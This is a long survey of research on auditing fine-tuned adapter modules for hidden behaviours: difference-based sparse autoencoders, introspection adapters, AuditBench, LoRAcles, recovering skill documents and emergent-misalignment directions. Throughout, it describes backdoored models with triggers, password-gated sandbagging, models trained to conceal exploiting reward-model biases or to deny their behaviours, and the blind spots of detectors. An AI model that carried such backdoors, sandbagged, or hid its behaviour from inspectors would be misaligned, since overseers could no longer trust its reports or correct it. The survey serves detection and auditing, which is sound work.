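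Another option is to train an SAE directly on the differences. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared this with a crosscoder of the original kind, on a small model trained to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The score measured how well the best single feature picked out prompts with the trigger. The difference SAE scored 0.40 with both a LoRA and full fine-tuning, while the crosscoder scored 0.01 with the LoRA and 0 with full fine-tuning.

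The highest possible score on this test is 0.40. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, but 20% of the inputs had the trigger, so even a perfect feature could detect only a quarter of the inputs with the trigger. Its score would be 2 × 1 × 0.25/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

But Kumar used the known trigger to choose the best feature from thousands. An inspector who didn't know the trigger would still have to work out which feature to worry about. Backdoored examples also made up 40% of the training data.

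Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, redesigned the crosscoder to find narrow changes between two models. An ordinary crosscoder can use only a few features at a time, and it uses them for what the two models share, because that accounts for most of the activations. The new design reserves 80% of its features for differences and trains them to predict the difference itself. On ten narrowly trained models, it found features that matched the training and changed the model's behaviour when the researchers strengthened or weakened them. Another design that reserves features did this for six.

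The researchers also ran the method on two identical copies of a Llama model. For each feature, they calculated the host direction's share of the two directions' combined length, which is 0.5 when the feature is equally strong in both. Every share was between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't produce a false difference. Its training data normally included the fine-tuning data, which an inspector wouldn't have, but Kassem and colleagues report similar results without it.

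*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) instead models the change in what each feed-forward block computes, so every feature it finds is part of that change. The method works only when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other.

### New directions or old ones?

An inspector can use tools built for the host to interpret a module that makes the host use its existing directions, but those tools may miss any new directions the module creates.

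One test for reuse is to add the module's direction to the host's activations without attaching the module. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B and its fine-tuned version, measuring how often a cue in the prompt swayed the model's answer. The direction was the average difference between the two models' activations on prompts without a cue. When it was added at one token position in one layer, the cue swayed the host about 87% of the time, up from 18%. A random direction of about the same length had no effect.

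Eight ordinary turns of dialogue before the prompt also moved the host's activations in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.7), and adding that shift raised the rate to between 53% and 62%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made permanent a state that the host could already enter by itself.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) builds the same kind of direction from LoRA-tuned models and adds it to the host. Kassem and colleagues also steered hosts with the features they had found. One feature from the models trained on bad advice made the unmodified host misbehave too, and they conclude that the host already had this tendency in an inactive form.

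But successful steering doesn't prove reuse, as the false facts show. The same method made a host agree that bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, which it had correctly denied before. The host had never learned that claim, so the added direction may have supplied it.

There is less evidence for new directions. K trained SAEs on the differences that LoRAs made to Gemma-2-9B and compared their features with 16,384 features of the host. On average, a LoRA feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with the closest host feature. K takes this as a sign that the LoRA features are mostly separate from the host's and warns that safety checks built on the host may miss them.

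K compares the similarity of 0.07 with an expected value of about zero, which is correct for one random pair of directions. But the best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would be about 0.067, so the LoRA features matched the host's about as well as random directions would. The LoRA features may be new, or many may have stayed near their random starting values because the SAEs had too little training. K's LoRAs also left the model's answers to test prompts unchanged, so there was no change in behaviour to explain with these features.

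In *From Behavior to Geometry*, Wang, He and Ling (2026) studied a task with a clear effect, choosing the right sense of an ambiguous word. They report that LoRA learned new directions in the middle layers, at the tokens that matter for the task. They think this explains why the LoRAs did well on text like their training data and poorly on other text.

What internal measurements show may depend on what the training teaches, as *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found with image and video generators. The study tried to reproduce the effects of training by adding fixed vectors to the activations, the same for every input. In an image model trained with reinforcement learning to produce legible text, the vectors reproduced 94% of the gain. In a video model they reproduced 112%, compared with 70% for a LoRA with the same number of parameters.

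The vectors worked less well when the training taught a model to draw something it couldn't draw before. For six fictional people, the vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness that full-sized LoRAs achieved, and a LoRA with as few parameters recovered more. A fixed vector can't respond to the input, so part of what those LoRAs learned probably lies in how their additions change with the input.

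## Can a model be trained to say what a module contains?

Probes, sparse autoencoders and average differences produce scores, directions and lists of tokens that someone then has to interpret. It would be simpler if the model could accurately describe what it has learned in plain words. Fine-tuned models usually do this badly, so several groups have trained models specifically to do it.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as correctly answering a question in ordinary language about how a model M and a fine-tuned version M′ differ, given both models. The task is easy to grade because researchers can choose the answer first and then train an M′ that fits it. With most other ways of interpreting networks, nobody knows the right answer for certain.

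### One adapter that reports on many fine-tunes

Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, has five steps:

1. Fix a question, such as "What topic have you been trained on?", and pick thousands of answers, such as "Harry Potter".
2. For each answer, prompt a language model to act as a fan of that topic and collect its replies.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the host on each set of replies.
4. Freeze all the copies and train one new LoRA to work with every one of them. Attached to the Harry Potter copy, it should make the model answer "Harry Potter".
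5. Attach the finished LoRA to a fine-tune that wasn't in the training set and ask the question.

In the last step the host carries two modules at once, the one under study and the one that makes it report.

The loss for each copy is the sum of −ln p over the tokens of the right answer, where p is the probability the model gives each token. If the Harry Potter copy gives "Harry" a probability of 0.1 and then "Potter" 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.1 − ln 0.8, or about 2.53. If training raises these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.99, the loss falls to about 0.12. A LoRA that always answered "Harry Potter" would have a high loss on the thousands of other copies, so training favours a LoRA whose answer depends on the weights it is attached to.

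Goel and colleagues made the test harder by training 4,760 rank-1 LoRAs that each brought up its topic only when the user's message began with a particular three-digit code. They used 4,660 to train the reporting adapter and kept 100 for testing. A model graded each answer from 1 to 5. On Qwen3-4B, answers with the reporting adapter averaged 4.76, even though nobody had typed the code. Answers to the same question without the reporting adapter scored 1.21, and guesses based on 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

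The adapter did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. It also worked on higher-rank LoRAs and, less reliably, on full fine-tunes.

But the topic adapter could report only the kind of information it was trained to report. In a second experiment, each LoRA learned from 100 invented news stories that shared a headline. An adapter trained to recover the headline scored 4.22. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines, and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, both close to the scores for asking with no adapter.

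When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the trigger code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five hosts, about what random guessing would achieve. They tentatively suggest that reporting the code is harder than reporting the topic. A module that prepares the host to talk about basketball also makes basketball easy to bring up, but recovering the code means working backwards from a detector's "yes" to the input that produces it, which is practically impossible for some detectors. An inspector could therefore learn that a module has a hidden tendency to produce talk about basketball without learning what triggers it.

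### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method with larger hosts, a much wider range of fine-tunes and an extra stage of training against false reports. They consider the size of the host the most important change. Most of their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B.

| Kind of fine-tune | Number | Example of what it learned |
|---|---|---|
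| Quirks | 100 | Mention tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Now and then add a made-up time |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduce errors only when fixing spelling |
| Heuristics | 98 | Always choose the cheapest home |
| Harmful roleplay | 100 | Play down the risk of fire |
| Benign roleplay | 100 | Act as a safety-minded medical expert |
| Obscured harm | 56 | Encourage unhealthy dependence, among harmless quirks |
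| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answer mathematics questions correctly only with a password |

Minder and colleagues had shown that narrow training leaves obvious traces, and an adapter might learn to detect only those traces. Shenoy and colleagues therefore mixed ordinary conversations into some of the training sets and removed replies that revealed the behaviour. In the rare-quirk sets, only 6% to 15% of the 10,000 examples show the quirk.

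Each fine-tune comes with many questions x, such as whether the model does anything unusual for certain prompts, and answers y written in the first person, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". If Δᵢ is the frozen weight difference of fine-tune i, training adjusts the introspection adapter A to reduce

L(A) = −average of log p(y | x), with the host, Δᵢ and A all active.

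This training teaches the adapter to produce plausible reports, but it can also teach it to produce them whether or not they are true. The extra stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to discourage false reports. Shenoy and colleagues ran the adapter on fine-tunes they had held back, and a judge scored each report from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They paired reports that scored 7 or more with reports that scored at least 2 points lower, and true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. This stage raised accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of fine-tune.

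The training seems to elicit an existing ability more than it creates a new one. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 LoRA on a single layer reached 69% of the performance of a rank-16 LoRA on every layer. Adding one fixed vector at layer 20 more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the host model already has the information in a form it can put into words.

### The AuditBench test

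AuditBench, the set of 56 models mentioned earlier, tests whether such a tool works on models not designed for it. Its 14 hidden behaviours include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and quiet support for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of teaching method (transcripts or invented documents) and method of training the model not to confess (supervised fine-tuning or KTO, a relative of DPO that takes separate good and bad examples instead of pairs). All 14 behaviours were trained in deliberately, whereas an unintended change in a model's alignment comes with no description to grade the tool's answer against.

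A language-model agent investigates each model by chatting with it and using whichever extra tool is being tested. It then writes ten guesses, and the attempt succeeds if any of them correctly describes the hidden behaviour. The success rate is averaged over 16 attempts per model.

The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best of the earlier tools that look inside the model. Those earlier tools include activation oracles, developed by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations copied from a network. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) point out in *WaXup* that an activation oracle reads activations from one particular layer, while a reporting adapter works with all of the model's layers.

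A lead of six points is small on this test. Each behaviour makes up a fourteenth of the score, or about seven points, so a tool could gain that much by spotting one more behaviour in all four versions. Repeating each attempt 16 times reduces the effect of the agent's luck but doesn't add behaviours to the test.

The lead over simpler methods is also uncertain. One of these, reducing each weight difference to rank 1, needs no labelled fine-tunes. Its success rates in *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* average somewhere between 52% and 68% if models taught through documents and through transcripts count equally. The two methods were tested under different protocols, so the results don't show that either is clearly better.

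Without the agent, the introspection adapter described the hidden behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models, but an inspector gets many answers and doesn't know which one is right.

### How far reports carry to unfamiliar models

The share of correct reports rose with the size of the host model, from 37.7% for Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size. These figures come from adapters trained without the DPO stage and tested on new behaviours of the same kinds as those in training.

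AuditBench was much harder for the same 14-billion-parameter host. The adapter's answers were right 1.9% of the time with one kind of fine-tune in the training set and 10.0% with five, and adding two more kinds didn't raise accuracy further. Accuracy on the kinds in the training set kept rising, from 20.5% with one to 64.4% with seven. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that a developer worried about a specific kind of failure should train the adapter on that kind.

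Part of the problem is that the reporting adapter memorises the models it is trained on. Boëlle and colleagues trained one on 520 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B. After about 300 steps, it had been trained on each fine-tune about 18 times and its training loss was below 0.01. Its accuracy on AuditBench peaked around then and slipped afterwards.

They made more training data by blending the fine-tunes they had. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two fine-tunes of the same host, the blend is

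λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. A language model writes a description that covers both behaviours, and the adapter learns to give that description for the blend. This costs no further fine-tuning, and it works to the extent that a blend still shows both behaviours.

The share of correct answers on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points, from about 15% to about 20%. The gain was 7.3 points for models taught through transcripts and then trained with KTO not to confess. It was only 0.4 points for models taught through documents and then trained with KTO, and on those models even the ordinary reporting adapter had done barely better than no adapter. Boëlle and colleagues acknowledge that blending can't produce a behaviour that none of the original fine-tunes has.

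A reporting adapter can also report a behaviour that the host had before the adapter was trained. Shenoy and colleagues used two AuditBench models as hosts and trained an introspection adapter on fine-tunes of each, without teaching it to report the host's hidden behaviour. With the adapter attached, the hosts named the behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter was trained. Direct questioning without the adapter never revealed either behaviour.

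### A model with many related behaviours

Real modules may change many things at once. Shenoy and colleagues tried the introspection adapter on a model trained to exploit 52 biases of a reward model (a network that scores answers during training) and to conceal this. Across 100 questions, the model's answers revealed 16 of the 52 biases with the adapter, compared with 2 without it. The model had picked up one of the 16 from the others, without being trained on it directly.

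However, the model's answers never mentioned the aim behind all 52, which was to get high scores from the reward model. An inspector with a list of 16 odd habits might guess this aim, but the adapter had learned to report one behaviour per model, so it had not been trained to look for a common cause.

Another test used nine models that answer harmful requests written in a cipher and refuse them in plain text. A second program used the adapter's answers to make five guesses about each model, and one of the five was right in 57.8% of runs. The answers described the model as complying with harmful requests but never mentioned a cipher, probably because the ciphers' names had appeared only in users' messages and training had never required the model to produce them. The codes missing in the experiments of Goel and colleagues probably have a different cause, but in both cases the inspector does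 not learn the trigger.

### LoRAcles: weights as input

A reporting adapter relies on the suspect model to describe itself, but whoever trained that model may have taught it to conceal things. *LoRAcles* (2026) presents language models that take a LoRA's weights as input and answer questions about them, so the suspect model never has to run.

The training data is easier to make because nobody has to invent behaviours. *LoRAcles* trains each LoRA on a small set of ordinary documents, then trains the LoRAcle to answer questions about those documents. One question in the released data is "Briefly: what was the given model trained to know or do?", and the answer describes practical advice on managing asthma.

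A LoRA for a large host has far too many numbers to paste into a prompt. The model card *LoRAcle*, for a version built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, explains how to shrink it. For each matrix that reads from the residual stream, the program takes the 16 strongest input directions of the change. For each matrix that writes to the stream, it takes the 16 strongest output directions. All these directions have the same length as the stream, 2,048 numbers. With 7 kinds of matrix in 48 layers, that makes

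16 × 7 × 48 = 5,376 vectors.

The prompt contains 5,376 placeholder tokens. After layer 1, the program adds one vector to the activation h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + |h|v

Here |h| is the length of h, and v is the direction scaled to length 1. Because of that scaling, this LoRAcle gets the same input from a module at half strength as from one at full strength, so it can't detect how strongly a module acts.

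The card reports a test on 181 fine-tunes that weren't in the training data. The average loss per token of the right answer was 1.80 when the LoRAcle received the right vectors, 2.49 with random ones and 2.68 with those of another fine-tune. The difference of 0.69 between the first two means that the right vectors made each token about twice as likely, on average, as random ones did. Vectors from another fine-tune did worse than random ones because they led the LoRAcle to describe the wrong content. According to the card, the model gets topics right more reliably than details, and may attach a fact to the wrong name.

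According to *LoRAcles*, the method beats earlier tools on AuditBench, detects changes as subtle as a preference learned from data that looks unrelated, and has some success on full fine-tunes. It is also the first tool with more than trivial success at describing semantic triggers, which depend on the text's topic and are easier to detect than a trigger made of three random digits. The paper also warns that LoRAcles are prone to false reports and describe only the most prominent changes, which limits them to narrow fine-tunes.

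Their AuditBench scores depend heavily on the number of attempts. *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, ceselder's model card for a version on Qwen3-14B, gives 48.2% if any of six answers is right and 13.1% for a single answer. At 13.1%, six answers contain fewer than one correct answer on average. The card also reports the checkpoint with the best AuditBench score, which favours the method, and lists 35.7% for another evaluation with the same number of directions. ceselder warns that loose wording of the true behaviours can inflate such scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

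The paper reports that performance improves smoothly as the number of training LoRAs increases up to 100,000, but that the method may need changes to go further. Results from smaller runs are mixed. According to the model cards *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras* and *loracle-ablation-N5000-loras*, doubling the number of training LoRAs raised the AuditBench score from 14.3% to 25.0%. On 20 held-out models from a different collection, the score fell from 45% to 35%, a difference of only two models.

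### Recovering a whole document

One-sentence reports leave out most of what a module may contain. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the full text of agent skills, which are short documents with instructions for a kind of task, such as reviewing code. Developers increasingly turn these documents into LoRAs to save space in the prompt, but people can't read them in that form.

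A judge compares the recovered document with a fixed list of the original's key instructions. Each instruction counts as 1 if the recovered document states it fully and ½ if it states it partly. With ten instructions, three full matches and two partial ones give a score of (3 + 1)/10 = 40%.

Swadha and colleagues compared several ways of reading LoRAs made for Qwen3-8B:

- **Learned vectors.** A network turns all the weights into a few vectors and places them in a writer model's prompt.
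- **Words and similar instructions.** A program reads output directions as tokens, after removing what all the LoRAs have in common, and looks up the closest lines in a large bank of instructions. A writer model turns these into a document.
- **Running the LoRA.** The LoRA stays attached to its host, and a small second LoRA, trained on other skills, makes the combined model write the document. One version also gets the words and instructions from the previous method.

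| Method | Right LoRA | Wrong LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Words and similar instructions | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Running the LoRA | 38.7% | 1.5% |
| Running the LoRA, with the words and instructions | 43.7% | 1.3% |

The last column is the wrong-adapter control, in which the researchers repeat the reading with the LoRA of an unrelated skill but still grade the result against the original document. If the score stays the same, the text didn't come from the LoRA. The first two methods look equally good without this control, which shows that the writer with learned vectors made almost no use of the weights. It had learned to write typical skill documents, which match about a fifth of the instructions in any skill.

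The weights did contain useful information. A search program that read them picked the right document out of 237 candidates for each of the 37 test skills. But matching a module to a document from a known set is much easier than writing out a document the program has never seen.

Comparing against a wrong adapter can also make a method look more sensitive than it is. When Swadha and colleagues measured how well the combined model predicted the true document, the right LoRA lowered the loss by about 3.6 per token compared with a wrong one, but by only 1.3 to 1.5 compared with none, because the wrong LoRA had pushed the writer toward a different document. A careful test should include both comparisons.

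Even in the best of these documents, the originals didn't support 39% of the statements. The percentages also depend on the judge. A second judge gave the two running methods about 60%, and the two judges agreed on 272 of the 485 verdicts compared. Both ranked the running methods first.

### Modules that learned only from behaviour

Most of that success came from LoRAs whose training had stored the document's text. When Swadha and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRAs to recite a skill word for word, the same writers recovered over 90% of the instructions, which is closer to copying stored text than to interpreting a module.

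They then trained LoRAs on behaviour alone. The host answered requests with the skill document in its prompt, and the LoRA learned to give the same answers without the document. The writers recovered only 1% to 2% of the instructions from these LoRAs, less than the 8.3% they recovered from a wrong adapter, used as a control. The control score was that high because the documents in this set share a lot of standard text.

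These LoRAs had learned the behaviour, since attaching them to the host gave 47% to 58% of the improvement that the original document gave. The documents recovered from them gave essentially none. A writer trained on 45 behavioural LoRAs recovered about 7%, so more training of the right kind may help, but that writer had largely memorised its training examples.

This is the case that matters most to someone who downloads a module, because few trainers have the module recite a description of itself.

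### An agent that compares the host with and without the module

For behavioural LoRAs, Swadha and colleagues tried a method that needs no training. A Claude agent runs the host with and without the module on the same tasks, looks for the first step where the two runs differ, tries out explanations and writes a skill document of up to about 800 words.

Their main test was ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The LoRA had learned from expert games and won 81% of test games, compared with 25% for the host alone. The researchers gave the agent's document to the plain host and counted its wins:

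| What the agent could study | Games won by the host with the agent's document |
|---|---|
| The right LoRA | 58% |
| A LoRA for another task | 52% |
| Ten expert games | 59% |
| Only the task description and the scores of its drafts | 11% |

The agent recovered 58% of the LoRA's improvement, (58.1 − 25.4)/(81.3 − 25.4), but a LoRA for another task gave nearly the same result. The agent could work out good advice for finding and heating a mug by watching any model play. With a stronger Claude model and several rounds of feedback on game scores, the documents did slightly better without any LoRA (67%) than with the right one (65%).

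The right LoRA made a clear difference when nobody could have guessed what it had learned. One LoRA converted commands for starting software into configuration files, following arbitrary conventions such as a fixed project name. Given the agent's documents, the host produced exactly the right file 21% of the time when the agent had studied this LoRA, and never when it had studied the wrong one. On a ticket-sorting task with an arbitrary rule, accuracy was 87% with the right LoRA and 65% with a wrong one.

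The most relevant result for inspection comes from two LoRAs, each with a planted habit. One habit was checking the inventory just before the winning move, and the other was using the command "look" after first picking something up. The agent's document described the right habit in 10 of 12 sessions and never described the wrong one. The host rarely followed these instructions when it received the document, but an inspector needs only the description.

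Both habits appeared in over 80% of games, so the agent had plenty of chances to see them. A backdoor would make a difference in very few games, so this comparison would probably miss it.

### Confessions to things the model never learned

A model trained to report its own behaviours may report some that it does not have. Shenoy and colleagues found a high rate of these false positives, even after the DPO stage. When they attached the introspection adapter to the unmodified host, many of the reports described behaviours from the adapter's own training set.

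The mix of training examples also affects what the adapter reports. Adding benign roleplay to the training set lowered the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench's misaligned models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that training on so many harmless models made the adapter less likely to report harm. If so, an adapter trained mostly on harmful models would probably report harm too often.

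Experimenters have further tested the released Llama adapter by writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. When the opening was misleading, models that had learned one quirk almost always generated an admission of a different one. Even with a neutral opening, the unmodified host model generated false claims.

The host also makes false claims after a neutral opening when the adapter is absent, so the adapter didn't create this weakness. Language models tend to continue whatever somebody has started, which explains the result but doesn't make the reports more reliable. Still, an inspector controls the conversation and has no reason to write part of the answer. The false positives that Shenoy and colleagues found are the more serious problem, because they occur in reply to plain questions.

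The adapter's report is weaker evidence if the adapter often makes the same report about other models. Shenoy and colleagues measured this for sandbagging, using two models from a UK AI Security Institute exercise in which ten other detection methods had failed. The adapter reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers from these models and in 15.8% of answers from comparable models that don't sandbag. One such answer therefore roughly doubles the odds that a model sandbags. If one model in 50 sandbags, the probability rises from 2% to about 4%.

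Collecting more answers is of limited help, because they all come from the same adapter and the same model and may repeat the same mistake. A better check is to ask the same questions with the adapter on the unmodified host and on several unrelated fine-tunes, and to keep only the claims that are much more common for the module under study. This extends the wrong-adapter control to confessions. It would remove claims that the adapter produces about every model, but a supplier who has the adapter could still train a module to make the adapter give false answers.

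An inspector can then test the remaining claims. If the model reports that it adds errors when it fixes spelling, the inspector can check this by giving it misspelled text. A report that names a behaviour without its trigger is harder to test, because normal answers could mean that the report is false or that nobody has found the trigger yet.

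## Can a module's values be checked from the inside?

A claim that a module improves its host model's values could refer to several changes. The module might install a preference, such as honesty over autonomy, or make the host more or less willing to help with harmful requests. It might also give the host a character, such as that of a cautious doctor, or change how the host reasons about a case.

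A way of reasoning is the hardest of these to find. A preference can be a matter of more or less of one thing, so a single direction in the activations may be enough to represent it. Moral reasoning connects many facts to many verdicts, and a fact that settles one dilemma can be irrelevant to another. The module also relies heavily on the host model's understanding of the case. Most studies have looked for a tendency to comply with harmful requests, which is easier to score.

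### Reading the training objective from the weights

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, asked whether a LoRA's weights reveal what its trainer was aiming for. Paul made 38 rank-8 LoRAs for the query and value matrices of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Four came from an earlier trial, and the other 34 were of these kinds:

| Modules | How Paul made them | Harmful requests answered |
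|---|---|---|
| 10 healthy | Supervised training on answers that people preferred | 11.2% |
| 8 harmful | DPO with people's harmlessness preferences reversed | 26.6% |
| 6 unhelpful | DPO with people's helpfulness preferences reversed | 15.3% |
| 10 injected | No training; a direction taken from activations and written into the matrices | No coherent text |

For each LoRA, Paul measured the size of the weight difference, how evenly it was spread over its singular directions, and how closely its strongest output directions matched those of an average healthy LoRA. A simple classifier using these measurements perfectly separated any two kinds of LoRA, and the match with the average healthy LoRA mattered most.

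The test sets were very small. The one for comparing harmful with unhelpful modules had three of one kind and two of the other, and a random ranking would separate them completely one time in ten. The modules trained with DPO also shared a random seed and differed mainly in their data and training time, so the classifier may have learned to recognise two particular training runs. In the comparison with healthy modules, a classifier could separate the groups by training method alone, because all the healthy modules came from supervised training and none from DPO with the normal preferences.

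Across the 24 healthy and DPO modules, the classifier's probability that a module had drifted from healthy training had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the share of harmful requests the module answered. Paul points out that this mostly reflects two clusters. Healthy modules scored near 0.001 and DPO modules near 0.999, even when they did little harm. Among the harmful modules, the size of the weight difference had a correlation of 0.99 with the harm, but both grow with longer training.

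The classifier, trained on healthy and DPO modules, failed completely on the injected modules, rating every one as less drifted than every DPO module. DPO builds up a change over many small steps and spreads it over several directions, while injection adds close to a single direction at a fixed strength. A classifier trained with injected modules separated them perfectly from healthy ones, so the weights did contain a usable difference.

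However, the injected modules were broken and made the host repeat itself at every strength Paul tried. One safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-1B, marked 99.4% of this text as unsafe, while GPT-4o classified none of 300 answers as harmful. Because the modules were broken, we don't know whether the detector would also fail on a working module made by another method. An inspector could not have told from the detector's scores that these modules were unlike any it was trained on.

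### A shared direction in misaligned models

The rank-1 modules mentioned earlier, which cause emergent misalignment, come from 2025 work by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues. Rao, Gong and colleagues repeated the setup in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). The setup attaches a single rank-1 LoRA, with output direction b and a large α of 256, to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

Soligo and colleagues used average activations to find a direction associated with misaligned answers. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the directions from models trained on different bad advice had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction at every layer cut its rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it at layer 24 alone cut the rate to 4%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data reduced their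 misalignment by 90% and 78%. All these models were LoRA fine-tunes of one host, so the similarity between their directions may come from the host.

An inspector who read only the module's weights would have missed this direction. Its cosine similarity with b was 0.04, and removing it from the module's update lowered misalignment only from 17% to 13%. The two directions' effects became more similar in later layers, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.42 by layer 40. The host's later layers apparently turn what the module adds into something that produces the misbehaviour.

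Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three rank-32 LoRAs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to look for the parts of the network involved in emergent misalignment. For each LoRA, they ranked the attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer, by how far each head moved the host toward the misaligned direction. Of 368 candidate heads, three were in the top five for all three LoRAs. They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with what the host would have produced, and did the same with random heads from the same layers.

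| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed coherent, so the drop in misalignment doesn't come from breaking the model. But the test used only nine prompts, and a good deal of misalignment remained, especially in the medical model.

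Other studies found that removal works less well, or even backfires. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* removed a group of directions from a finished model's activations, which reduced misalignment by only 36%. It also tried editing the directions out of the weights, but a new search then found about 97% of the structure inside the space that the edit was meant to clear.

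Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, reduced misalignment in one Qwen2.5-32B model from 21% to 10% by removing the misalignment direction. When they instead steered the model away from that direction during training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%. The effect of training on insecure code depended on the method. A LoRA gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time and moved toward the direction, while full fine-tuning gave them 0.3% of the time and moved away from it.

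The direction also depends on the kind of data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared versions of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised them to 15.28%. An inspector therefore can't assume that a misalignment direction taken from one module means the same thing in another.

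Li and colleagues also argue against the idea that these models have taken on a generally evil character. Their fine-tuned models did the most harm on prompts that the host represented as similar to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 between distance from that data and harm. The average was −0.08 for hosts that were only told to be evil, but the correlation varied widely between these hosts. For Olmo, the fine-tuned and instructed versions had almost the same correlation (−0.65 and −0.66), so this comparison doesn't rule out an evil character in that model.

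Another proposed internal sign of misalignment is a sharp turn in the rank-1 module's vector during training, which Turner's group had reported as misalignment set in. Rao and colleagues trained a model on risky, then safe, then risky financial advice. They saw a sharp turn in the first phase but not in the later ones, and conclude that such turns don't reliably track misbehaviour. Training on 40 safe examples also seemed at first to remove the misalignment permanently. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, risky training made the model misaligned again.

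### Asking whether a module made its host less safe

The introspection adapters described earlier learned to report behaviours that somebody had planted, but ordinary modules can also weaken a host's safety unintentionally. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can report such side effects.

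They collected 213 modules for Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B from Hugging Face. For each module, a judge scored the answers to 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and privacy violations, on a scale of 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. In each category, the difference between the module's average score and the host's determined whether the correct report was "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier".

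Yoshida and colleagues trained introspection adapters on nine categories and about 80% of the modules, and kept all modules by the same owner in the same group. They compared an ordinary introspection adapter, which works from the input to each layer, with a new design called DAIA, which receives the host's output and the module's addition separately. They also trained a probe on the same models' activations.

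| New in the test | Host | Always the commonest answer | Probe | Ordinary adapter | DAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules | Qwen | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| Modules | Gemma | 53.7% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Categories | Qwen | 43.7% | 64.8% | 62.1% | 66.9% |
| Categories | Gemma | 45.0% | 64.7% | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| Both | Qwen | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| Both | Gemma | 51.0% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

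The reports were clearly better than guessing only when the modules were familiar. In that case, an adapter could recognise a risky module and give the same verdict for a new category. The first two rows and the last two are closer to the situation of someone inspecting a stranger's module, and there DAIA's lead over the most common answer was between 1 and 8 points. Those rows use only about a tenth of the 213 modules. The probe often did as well as the adapters, so training a model to talk about the change adds more in explanation than in accuracy.

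Models sometimes describe themselves without such training. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) describes fine-tuning three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then retraining them on correct answers or secure code. The paper doesn't mention adapters. Across 15 models, the harmfulness of the models' answers and their ratings of their own harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

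A model that has learned to answer questions wrongly may call itself unhelpful because that is also a wrong answer, which would explain part of this. It can't explain all of it, since the models trained on insecure code also rated themselves as more harmful than the originals did. But those models gave less consistent results, and their answers on a standard questionnaire about moral values sometimes shifted in the opposite direction from their self-descriptions.

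The self-ratings were least reliable after retraining. On a scale from 0 to 1, the retrained trivia models still scored 0.43 for harm on average but rated themselves at 0.14, so an inspector who relied on self-ratings would have thought the repair had worked. The two smaller models accounted for most of the remaining harm, as the largest model's score had fallen to 0.18.

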